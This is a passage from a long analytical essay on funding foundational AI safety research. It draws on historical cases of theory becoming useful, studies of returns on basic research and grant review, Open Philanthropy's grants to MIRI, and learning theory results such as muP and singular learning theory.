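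American steamboats offer the best chance to separate the causes. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate that explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.006 in 1851, with large swings from year to year. They attribute the decline to gradual improvements in equipment and in how owners ran their boats. An 1838 law with feeble inspections had no detectable effect. A much stronger law in 1852 required inspectors to test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure. In 1853 the rate was 0.002, compared with nearly 0.010 projected from the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an actual rate of 0.002 and a projected rate of 0.004. Other changes may explain some of the difference, such as a new pump that kept a boiler supplied with water while the boat was docked, but the testing probably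 helped a good deal.

Research on boilers themselves also helped. From 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly funded by the federal government, tested the popular explanations for explosions. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, one respected engineer believed that water added to an overheated boiler turned instantly into explosive steam. The experimenters tried it and found that the pressure fell. They also burst boilers in a quarry, which showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. In other tests, they measured how metals behaved at high temperatures.

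Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their statistics don't test this. They also report that few people on the rivers knew of the research until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report containing long extracts from the research. Most of the fall in the explosion rate came before then.

Scientific backing didn't guarantee a useful device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a safety guard that came out of government-funded research and relied on an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. It apparently worked badly, the engineers on board detested it, and by the early 1860s it was no longer in use.

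Hoogland's account therefore has the relation between safety and theory partly backwards. Fressoz argues that the need to write safety standards led French physicists, from Ampère to Regnault, to study the steam engine. The 1817 committee's advice needed no new physics, but it went unenforced for more than thirty years because Parliament didn't regulate boilers on passenger steamships until the early 1850s.

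The steam engine is thus a better precedent for testing, inspection and accident investigation than for deep theory. It could be a misleading precedent for those methods too if, as Altair fears, people get only one chance with AI. But the history of steam can't support that fear, because the fear depends on AI being different from steam.

### What an observer could have seen beforehand

An observer might have been able to tell that a theory was likely to become useful from three features: someone already wanted the result, the theory included a proof of what was possible, and it involved a quantity that engineers could already measure.

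| Work | First practical result | Known user | Proof of what was possible | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | Cocks's cipher, 1973 | No | No | No |
| Boole's algebra, 1847 | Circuit design, 1937 | No | No | No |
| Radon's theorem, 1917 | CT scanner, 1971 | No | Yes, but unknown to the inventors | No |
| Boiler experiments, 1830s | Steamboat law, 1852 | Yes | No | Pressure, strength of metal |
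| Shannon's limit, 1948 | Turbo codes, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Signal power, error rate |
| Gallager's codes, 1960 | Rediscovery, mid-1990s | Yes | Yes | Signal power, error rate |
| Ellis's proof, 1970 | Cocks's cipher, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Computing time |

Work with a known user took between 3 and 45 years to produce a practical result, and work without one took between 54 and 210. This suggests that having a known user may shorten the wait, but these are a few famous cases, and they don't fit the pattern neatly. Gallager had all three advantages and still waited some 35 years. In 1963 a well-informed observer could have seen that his codes addressed the right problem, but would have had trouble predicting when computers would be cheap enough to run them.

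### The theories missing from the list

Catastrophe theory, which Hoogland counts among the things that helped, is a better example of an admired theory that never found its intended use. René Thom developed it in the 1960s, long after boilers had become much safer. It classifies the ways a smoothly changing system can suddenly jump, and there are only seven for a broad class of systems with up to four controlling factors. Thom hoped it would explain how living things acquire their shapes, and in the 1970s Christopher Zeeman and others applied it to stock-market crashes, prison riots and aggression in dogs. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued that many of these applications were badly founded, and most of them produced nothing lasting. The mathematics is correct, and physicists still use it to study light and buckling structures. Singular learning theory draws on related mathematics,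 and although this doesn't count against it, catastrophe theory is hardly a precedent in its favour.

Whether research counts as a success can also depend on the field in which it is judged. In 1867 William Thomson proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, and his friend Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots in the hope of explaining the chemical elements. Thomson's theory was wrong, but a century later biologists used the mathematics of knots to study how enzymes cut and rejoin DNA. Tait's work is therefore a success in the history of biology, even though it failed in chemistry and a funder who wanted a theory of atoms by 1880 would not have got one.

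A list of successes leaves out the theories that nobody ever used. It also makes the delay between a theory and its use look too short, because it includes only theories that have already been used. Suppose many theories from 1900 will eventually be useful, after delays spread evenly between 0 and 300 years. Someone looking back in 2026 would see only those that took 126 years or less, and would calculate an average delay of 63 years when the true average is 150.

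Treating a whole field as one theory also distorts the record. RSA uses a small and very old part of number theory, but people cite it as if it justified the whole subject.

### An agenda with a few years to run

Theory in AI safety need not take as long to become useful as it did in these historical cases. Cocks's cipher, Gallager's codes and the CT scanner all needed computers that earlier generations lacked, whereas AI researchers already have plenty of computing power. Their work also has known potential users, since AI developers want their models to behave as intended. In machine learning, a theory of how to transfer training settings from small models to large ones came into use within a few years.

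Ellis's proof is the most encouraging precedent for a short deadline. He turned a user's complaint into a precise question and proved that an answer existed, and the mathematics Cocks needed was already in textbooks. This gives some support to deconfusion, because Ellis's contribution was conceptual and contradicted what every expert believed. But he started from a problem the armed forces already had, and anyone could check whether a proposed cipher let the right person read the message. Much of agent foundations still lacks such a test. Its theory is promising, but as with Boole's algebra in 1847, nobody can yet say which practical problems it will solve.

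If someone proved ARC's matching sampling principle, the result would resemble Shannon's theorem. Researchers would know that a suitable estimator exists for random networks, but they would still have to find one that works on trained models. That kind of search took less than four years after Ellis's proof and 45 years after Shannon's. Experimenters can already measure some quantities from singular learning theory, but no one has proved how much warning these quantities could give of a dangerous change.

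A funder can therefore use the cases to ask what an agenda is still missing and whether anyone else is likely to supply it in time. The funder can't use them to estimate the chance of success, because that would require a sample of research chosen before anyone knew how it turned out.

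## How often basic research pays off, and whether reviewers can predict it

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know what it was getting for its research money, so it made the first large attempt to count cases of useful research instead of collecting famous ones. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) describes how teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other military systems, such as the Polaris missile and a navigation satellite, with the older systems they had replaced. The teams looked for science and technology that the older systems lacked, and traced each item back to the people who first had the idea and tested it. They counted each such episode as one "event" and found 710.

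The study's director and Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw it, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. Nearly 95% addressed an already recognised defence need.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a rival study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES. It traced the events that led to five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). About 70% of those events were "nonmission" research, done without the application in mind.

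### How two studies reached opposite answers

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. TRACES went back to the 1850s and found that nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight counted nothing from before the end of the Second World War and left out anything already in the older system. Suppose an invention rests on 70 pieces of undirected research, 60 of them more than 20 years old, and 30 pieces of recent applied work. Looking back 20 years would capture 10 undirected pieces out of 40, or 25%, while looking back a century would capture all 100 pieces, 70% of them undirected.

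Different definitions also explain part of the drop from 25% to 0.3%. Hindsight classified basic research as "directed" if it served an assigned problem, however deep it was, and its definition of an event favoured ideas that had later been tested for use. TRACES could count research as nonmission if it had no *specific* application, which includes a lot of work by people who had a general application in mind. Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor, one of its few scientific events, counted as much as a better torpedo component.

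Each sponsor's study reached a conclusion that suited the sponsor, but the Defense Department was fairly frank about the limits of its own. The final report says that the teams had about three months for each system and did not examine the role of basic science. Sherwin's summary adds that undirected science seems to reach engineers mainly as established theory, through textbooks and university courses, and may well prove valuable over 50 years or more.

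The delays are more useful than the percentages for judging a foundational agenda. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. This fits the historical cases in which theory advanced faster once it had a known user.

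### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known medical study of this kind in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease, then worked with specialists to identify 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. They judged that 62% of the articles reported basic research, and that 41% had no clinical purpose when the work was done. They counted an article as basic if the researchers tried to find the mechanism behind what they observed, so a study of sick patients could qualify.

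Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study and concluded that, as reported, it was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then developed their own method, surveying experts to find the five most important advances in intensive care for newborn babies and using citation databases to find the research behind each one. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic, and the delay between research and advance was about 17 years.

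They warn against reading too much into these figures, which is fair because they changed the field of medicine and the way of choosing articles, among other things. Their result shows that the figure depends heavily on the method, though not that the true figure for heart and lung medicine is below 62%. That dependence is a problem for a study that people have cited for decades in favour of funding basic research.

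### From shares to rates

A funder can't use any of these studies to estimate how likely a project is to pay off, because they all start from successes and trace them back to earlier research. Suppose 100,000 undirected projects produced 70 of the key results behind some set of inventions, and 10,000 applied projects produced the other 30. Undirected research would account for 70% of the results, but an applied project would have been more than four times as likely to produce one.

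Later researchers had databases large enough to start from the research instead. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) used citations to link 32 million research articles to 4.8 million US patents. Articles that a patent cites are at distance one, articles that those articles cite are at distance two, and so on. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent, typically at a distance of two to four. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

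The 80% figure is weak evidence of a high success rate because citations multiply quickly. If ten later articles cite each article, the original has a thousand descendants after three steps, and a patent citing any one of them is enough to connect it to the original. The link may also be trivial, since authors cite plenty of work they didn't need.

Azoulay and colleagues came closer to measuring cause and effect in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019). Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score applications by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes that cover particular diseases, so one institute may fund an application while another rejects an equally good one. By comparing research areas that gained extra funding this way with areas that didn't, they estimated that an additional $10 million of public money led to 2.7 more patents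 by drug and biotechnology companies. In a study of about 365,000 NIH grants, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) found that roughly 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic grants did so about as often as applied ones.

This is much better evidence for basic research than the older studies provide. It comes from a field where companies read the journals, test the findings and patent what works. Foundational safety research has no comparable industry and no outcome as easy to count as a patent, so a funder can't apply the 30% figure to AI safety.

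### What review scores predict

Knowing the average return on basic research would help a funder decide how much to spend on it, but not which applicants to back. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tested whether reviewers can predict which grants will be most productive, using more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents that built on the work. The relationship held after controlling for the applicant's record and institution, so the scores apparently reflected something about the proposals themselves.

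Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the top fifth and found that the scores barely distinguished the more productive grants from the less productive ones. Both findings can be right, because telling a strong proposal from a weak one is easier than ranking the strong ones. The second finding matters more to a funder that can support only about one application in ten, such as AISI's Alignment Project, which funded 60 of more than 800 applications.

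Both studies cover only grants that the NIH funded, so they can't show what rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. They also measure success largely by citations, which favor work that other scientists already know how to use. An unusual research agenda could be valuable and still get few citations for years.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the NIH, and found that two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different ones. But all 25 had won funding. Erosheva and colleagues (2021) showed that looking only at good applications can push measured agreement to zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range of applications.

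In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, machine learning's leading conference, ran a similar experiment by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the conference's submissions years later and found that reviewers' quality scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but had little ability to predict which of the good ones would matter.

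If nobody can rank the best applications, a funder may as well choose among them by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for some grants since 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have tried versions of it. Funders have so far learned more from these trials about who applies and how applicants feel about lotteries than about whether lottery winners do worse research. With large enough groups, a funder could find out by comparing projects chosen at random with projects chosen by a panel's ranking, which would also show how much the ranking adds.

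### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

AI safety has one case in which a funder published its reviews, the researchers' forecasts of those reviews, and its reasons for the grants that followed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI picked five of its best recent results, all in agent foundations and mostly by newer staff, as the funder had asked. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the reading of the written papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

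The funder asked separately how much progress MIRI had made and how much that progress would matter. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might do in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

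Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, because it wasn't sure of its own verdict, wanted more people and more kinds of thinking in a very small field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem years before most others. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much expert reviewers can disagree. For a paper on making predictions when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays, one outside reviewer thought a junior professor or post-doc would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. The other outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. For a paper on getting a proof-checking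 system to reason about itself, a reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. Two of Open Philanthropy's own advisers read that paper. One thought it about as promising for safety as other proposals, and the other thought it less promising than usual.

### A forecast made before the reviews

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote down his predictions before the reviews came back, so they can be checked against the results. He reports them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). For the paper on delayed answers, he gave an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 57% "meh" and 35% bad. Both outside reviews were clearly negative. For the paper on self-reasoning, he gave only a 10% chance of good, but the outside review was favorable. He also said he would be quite surprised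 by serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found several gaps in a proof, which the reviewer thought were probably fixable. Soares correctly predicted the generally unenthusiastic reception but got some details wrong.

He also warned that the paper on delayed answers was exciting mainly in combination with another of the five. The other paper showed how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The paper on delayed answers was about learning from patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simple methods for these two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

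Open Philanthropy then changed its mind because of logical induction. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), a very positive review of that work by an outstanding machine learning researcher was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The reviews of the separate papers had given little hint of this. As Soares had said beforehand, judging an agenda one finished paper at a time can miss a result that depends on combining two papers.

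The new review was still one person's opinion, and it was mainly about the quality of the research. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical that the research would be useful. Open Philanthropy had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and on that basis it raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year.

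### Dewey's ten percent

In 2017, Dewey quantified his doubts about MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design, which sought a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research existed, and about a 10% chance after allowing for other research.

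His main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. If such descriptions were going to work for advanced systems, he would have expected some to work for current ones. He also found few AI researchers who strongly advocated this approach. He knew this evidence was imperfect, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, and he thought it was good philosophy. He also expected more from using human examples and feedback to train AI systems to reason.

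Soares replied that basic theory tells researchers which formal tools fit a problem and whether they are making progress, as Bayesian probability does in machine learning. He didn't expect each open problem in the agenda to match a particular way AI could fail. So he and Dewey disagreed about what an early success would look like. Dewey wanted to see the theory help with an existing system, while Soares thought its benefits would be more diffuse. The argument continued for years, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field.

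Dewey still favoured keeping the work at about its existing size, because few other funders would support it and a small programme would let people find out if they had underrated it. This is a sensible way to treat a 10% estimate that might be wrong.

### What followed

Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept growing. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7.7 million. It saw the pros and cons much as before, but a committee now set the amounts by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) estimated that Open Philanthropy would provide roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The four general grants from 2016 to 2020 total about $14.6 million.

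Eight months after announcing the largest of these grants, MIRI reported in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In it, Soares says he isn't sure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The reviewers had read work from a different programme, and MIRI kept most of the 2017 programme private by default. So as the grants grew, outsiders could review less of the work they were paying for.

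The advisers' forecast about deep learning looks good so far. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and deep learning has produced all the most capable AI systems. In 2024, MIRI's own leaders gave up hope that agent foundations would yield significant results in time. Dewey's preference for learning from human examples and feedback has also held up, at least as a guess about which methods developers would use.

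The case is much weaker evidence on whether 10% was the right number, because a single failure barely distinguishes a 10% chance of success from a 1% chance. The forecasters also influenced the outcome, since Open Philanthropy declined in 2016 to fund the extra researchers, and a smaller team was less likely to succeed.

Its other prediction, that supporting MIRI would bring capable people into the field, may have been more accurate. MIRI's staff in 2020 included Evan Hubinger, who later led an alignment team at Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who went on to run the safety organisation Redwood Research. Nobody knows whether they would have found similar jobs without MIRI, but a funder who judged MIRI only by its theorems would have missed this possible benefit.

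Later donations are poor evidence of whether research paid off. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. By then MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, so the gift doesn't show that its earlier research succeeded.

### Keeping score

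Open Philanthropy could have learned more from the same grants if it had been more specific in 2016. Its best prediction, about deep learning and the next 20 years, had a condition and a date but no probability, only the phrase "especially unlikely", which could mean 10% or 1%. It also said it would probably want a stronger case for relevance or impressive new results within two years, without saying who would judge them or what would count as impressive.

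A funder that wants to measure how well its reviewers predict results needs to record each reviewer's forecast separately, before any discussion, because an average doesn't show who was right. The forecasts should cover the research itself, whereas the hundreds of predictions Open Philanthropy's staff have recorded about grants are typically about hiring and renewals. For a theory grant, reviewers could estimate the chances that a named conjecture is proved within three years, that the theory correctly predicts a measurement on a network it wasn't fitted to, and that a developer uses the result within eight years. Someone with no stake in the grant should then judge whether each prediction came true.

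The funder also has to track the applicants it turned down, which hardly any funders do. Some will find money elsewhere, and their results show what the panel missed. The only good way to estimate what the others would have achieved is to fund a few applications at random from the group just below the cut-off.

Comparing a panel's choices with random ones requires more grants than any one funder of foundational safety research makes. If the panel's choices succeeded 20% of the time and random ones 10%, a funder would need about 200 grants of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Early successes are more common, so comparing those takes fewer grants. If 60% of the panel's choices passed a first test, against 40% of the random ones, about 100 of each would be enough. Several funders could reach that number within a few years if they asked the same questions and pooled the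 answers.

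## Whether learning theory predicts the behaviour of real neural networks

A funder can ask reviewers to forecast whether a theory will correctly predict a new measurement only if the theory makes such predictions. Learning theory makes more of them than the other foundational agendas do. Its record includes a clear success, a long failure and several results that are hard to score.

### What a mechanics of learning should do

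Simon and colleagues want their proposed mechanics of learning to meet seven criteria. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the equations of training rather than from assumptions about how networks turn out. It should be mathematical, and it should make predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can confirm. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. Humility matters more than it may seem to, because if a theory has no stated limits, its defenders can dismiss any failed prediction as outside its scope.

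Simon and colleagues also answer people who think such a theory is impossible or unimportant. They respond to the complaint that researchers have tried for decades by arguing that deep learning's practical success is recent, so theorists have many new regularities to explain and can check their answers quickly. They concede that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, but expect "local theories" of small pieces to be useful sooner. Others object that equations about weights can't describe a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. In response, Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary, and accept that theirs is the farthest from psychology, which covers most of what people fear from AI.

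### The edge of stability

In gradient descent, the basic method of training, a computer works out how the loss (a measure of the network's error) would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little way downhill. The learning rate, η, sets how far. Suppose there is only one weight, *x*, and the loss is the parabola ½*ax*², where *a* is its curvature. The slope at *x* is *ax*, so one step moves the weight to

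*x* − η*ax* = (1 − η*a*)*x*

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − η*a*. The weight settles only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires *a* to be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 15 the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps across the valley but lands half as far from the bottom each time. At a curvature of 25 the factor is −1.5, and the weight moves farther away with every jump.

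A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its *sharpness* is the largest of these curvatures. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at various learning rates, using the whole dataset at every step. In each case the sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovered at or just above it. On a parabola, curvature above 2/η would make the weights diverge, but these networks kept training, at what Cohen and his co-authors called the edge of stability.

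Researchers later explained why the sharpness stays near 2/η. Real valleys are not parabolas, and as the weights bounce from side to side, the changing shape of the valley pushes them towards a flatter part. The bouncing then dies down, and the sharpness slowly rises again. By 2025, theorists could split the path of the weights into a smooth average path and the oscillations around it. Simon and colleagues report that the resulting predictions closely match experiments on realistic networks.

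The plateau was therefore an experimental surprise, and only the later equations for the path count as successful predictions. These equations are impressive, but they mainly cover training on the whole dataset at once, whereas developers normally use small random batches. Nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. It is also unclear how curvature affects what a network learns, which is what someone worried about the network's behaviour would want to know.

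### Choosing a learning rate on a small model

Developers would like to choose the learning rate on a small model, because trying ten values at full size means paying for ten large training runs. Under the usual conventions this doesn't work well, because the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer).

A learning rate that works for a small network can make training fail in a wider one, and a rough calculation shows why. In a network of width *n*, a neuron adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are random at first, so most of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as √*n*. Starting with weights of around 1/√*n* keeps the sum about the same at any width. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Under Adam, a common training method, each weight moves by roughly the learning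 rate η per step whatever the width, which changes the sum by roughly *n*η. At the same learning rate, the sum therefore changes about four times as much per step in a network four times as wide.

*Maximal update parametrisation*, or µP, corrects for this. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote each training setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width *n*, then asked which powers keep training well behaved in an infinitely wide network. Apart from choices that make training explode or do nothing, they found only two kinds of behaviour. Either the network's internal features stay frozen at their random starting values, or they change as the network learns, as they do under µP. For Adam, µP requires the learning rate of the inner layers to shrink in proportion to 1/*n* and the final layer to start with smaller weights than usual. If the theory is right, the best constant under µP should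 be nearly the same at every width.

Yang, Hu and others tested this in 2022 by training transformers of different widths on Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual conventions, but barely changed under µP. They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the main training run.

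This is close to the best predictive validation in deep learning. The theorists derived the rule first, tested it on a much larger system than the one they had tuned, and would have wasted an expensive training run if it had failed. It also passes the test that Nanda's team sets for theory, because engineers can see whether the rule saves them money.

The method still works better than the theory can explain. The mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and doesn't determine how wide a real one has to be before its best settings stop changing. Later researchers found evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine those settings. Others have extended the method to depth, the number of layers. Two ways of shrinking each layer's contribution both give stable training, but they lead transformers to noticeably different solutions, and theorists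 don't yet know which to study.

### Guarantees too weak to fail

µP helps a developer to train a network but doesn't explain why the trained network works on data it has never seen. Classical learning theory tried to answer that question with guarantees. One of the simplest applies to a learner that picks one of *N* possible functions after seeing *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than

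√[(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*]

Suppose a network with 500,000 parameters is trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. If each parameter is stored in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 16 million possible networks. With δ at 5%, the formula guarantees that the error rate on new images is at most about 1,050 percentage points higher than on the training images, which is no guarantee at all because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Lowering this bound to 10 points would take about 550 million images, yet in practice such a network classifies new digits very well after training on 50,000.

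More refined versions of this approach have the same problem. A large network can often fit images whose labels are random, and a function that has memorised random labels does no better than guessing on new images. A guarantee that covers every function the network could fit has to hold for those functions too.

These theorems are true, but no measurement on a large network could have contradicted them, so they are much weaker evidence of progress than a cruder prediction that could fail.

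If someone could describe the trained network in 2,000 bits instead of 16 million, using a scheme fixed before training, the formula's guarantee would be about 12 percentage points. So a network with a short description of this kind should generalise well, but this doesn't explain why training finds such networks when so many complicated ones fit the data equally well.

### The free energy formula

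Singular learning theory starts from the observation that counting parameters overstates a network's complexity. Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its loss is (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with a loss below a small ε form a narrow strip, whose area shrinks in proportion to √ε. If the loss were *u*² + *v*², they would form a disc, whose area shrinks in proportion to ε. In general, the volume of such settings shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*, so λ is ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc. If the data determine all *d* parameters of a model, λ is *d*/2, but in neural networks it can be far smaller.

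The theory's central formula, due to the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss per example at the best parameter setting. The *multiplicity*, *m*, is a whole number that slightly corrects how the volume shrinks. The *free energy*, *F*, is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model assigns to the data across all parameter settings, so a lower free energy means a better explanation. The first term falls as the model becomes more accurate, and the second rises as it becomes more complex. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the last two terms differently, as the extra length of a message that uses the model to encode the data.

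A network can reach many different solutions, so researchers apply the formula to the neighbourhood of each one. The exponent there is the *local learning coefficient*. As Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning*, it determines which of several equally accurate solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. (A Bayesian learner keeps every parameter setting in play and reweights them all as evidence arrives.)

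The formula also predicts that learning should happen in stages. Suppose one solution is simple, with a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The complex solution reduces the total loss by 0.01 per example but adds a penalty of 40 log *n*. With 10,000 examples the penalty is larger than the reduction, so the formula favours the simple solution. The two are equal at about 43,000 examples. Because these quantities are exponents in a probability, nearly all the probability moves from the simple solution to the complex one over a fairly small range of *n* around that point. Physicists call such a jump a phase transition.

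*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent, which follows a single path and may not reach the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. In small networks, estimates of the local coefficient jump when new internal structure forms during training, though the validation so far is preliminary. Because the estimates change as the structure forms, they describe training but can't be used to predict the structure in advance.

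### What the theory does not explain

In 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalise. His example is a model that fits curves by adding up powers of *x*. The constant term is a single parameter, but the coefficient of *x*⁴ is five parameters multiplied together. With one data point, at (1, 1), a flat line and the curve *x*⁴ both fit. Only one value of the constant gives the flat line, but infinitely many sets of five numbers multiply to 1. Skalse concludes that the preference for redundant parameters that the theory predicts would favour the more complicated curve. On this view, a low learning coefficient goes with simplicity only if the architecture represents simple functions redundantly. Neural networks probably do, but then that fact explains generalisation and the rest of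 the theory adds little.

Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, had not checked Skalse's particular example but agreed that one could build a model of this kind. He said the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data *can* generalise, but doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He accepted that some introductions to the theory had left readers with the wrong impression. He saw its value in understanding phase transitions, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that Skalse could have set out both what people want from the theory and what it currently offers.

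Murfet's concession makes the theory easier to judge, because it can now be tested on transitions. Dmitry Vaintrob raises another objection, which applies to transitions too. He argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that in a model with very many parameters, the formula's errors could be enormous for any realistic amount of data. Only experiments can settle how much this matters.

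### Timaeus's experiments

Researchers cannot calculate the local learning coefficient of a large network exactly, so they estimate it by randomly varying the weights near their trained values, favouring low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus described how a version that measures one part of a network at a time led to the discovery of a new circuit in language models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies related measurements to a language model with 14 million parameters and groups the text patterns the model responds to into 510 clusters, such as capitalised words or variable names at the start of equations. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their examples.

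Urdshals and colleagues tested the coefficient on larger models. The theory implies that a network with a lower coefficient should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. They measured how coarsely they could round the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by 0.5, using checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Over much of training, the precision a model needed increased almost linearly with its estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

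That is less impressive than it sounds, because both quantities rise steadily during training, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. The fits also left out some checkpoints. The paper acknowledges that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) is the most practical test so far. It studies a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers let the weights of a trained reward model wander as before. They noted which settings of the weights did better on each of its 74,508 training examples, and which did better on questions where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. If the same settings did well on an example and on these questions,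 counting that example more heavily in training should make the model better at the questions. They reweighted the examples accordingly and trained again.

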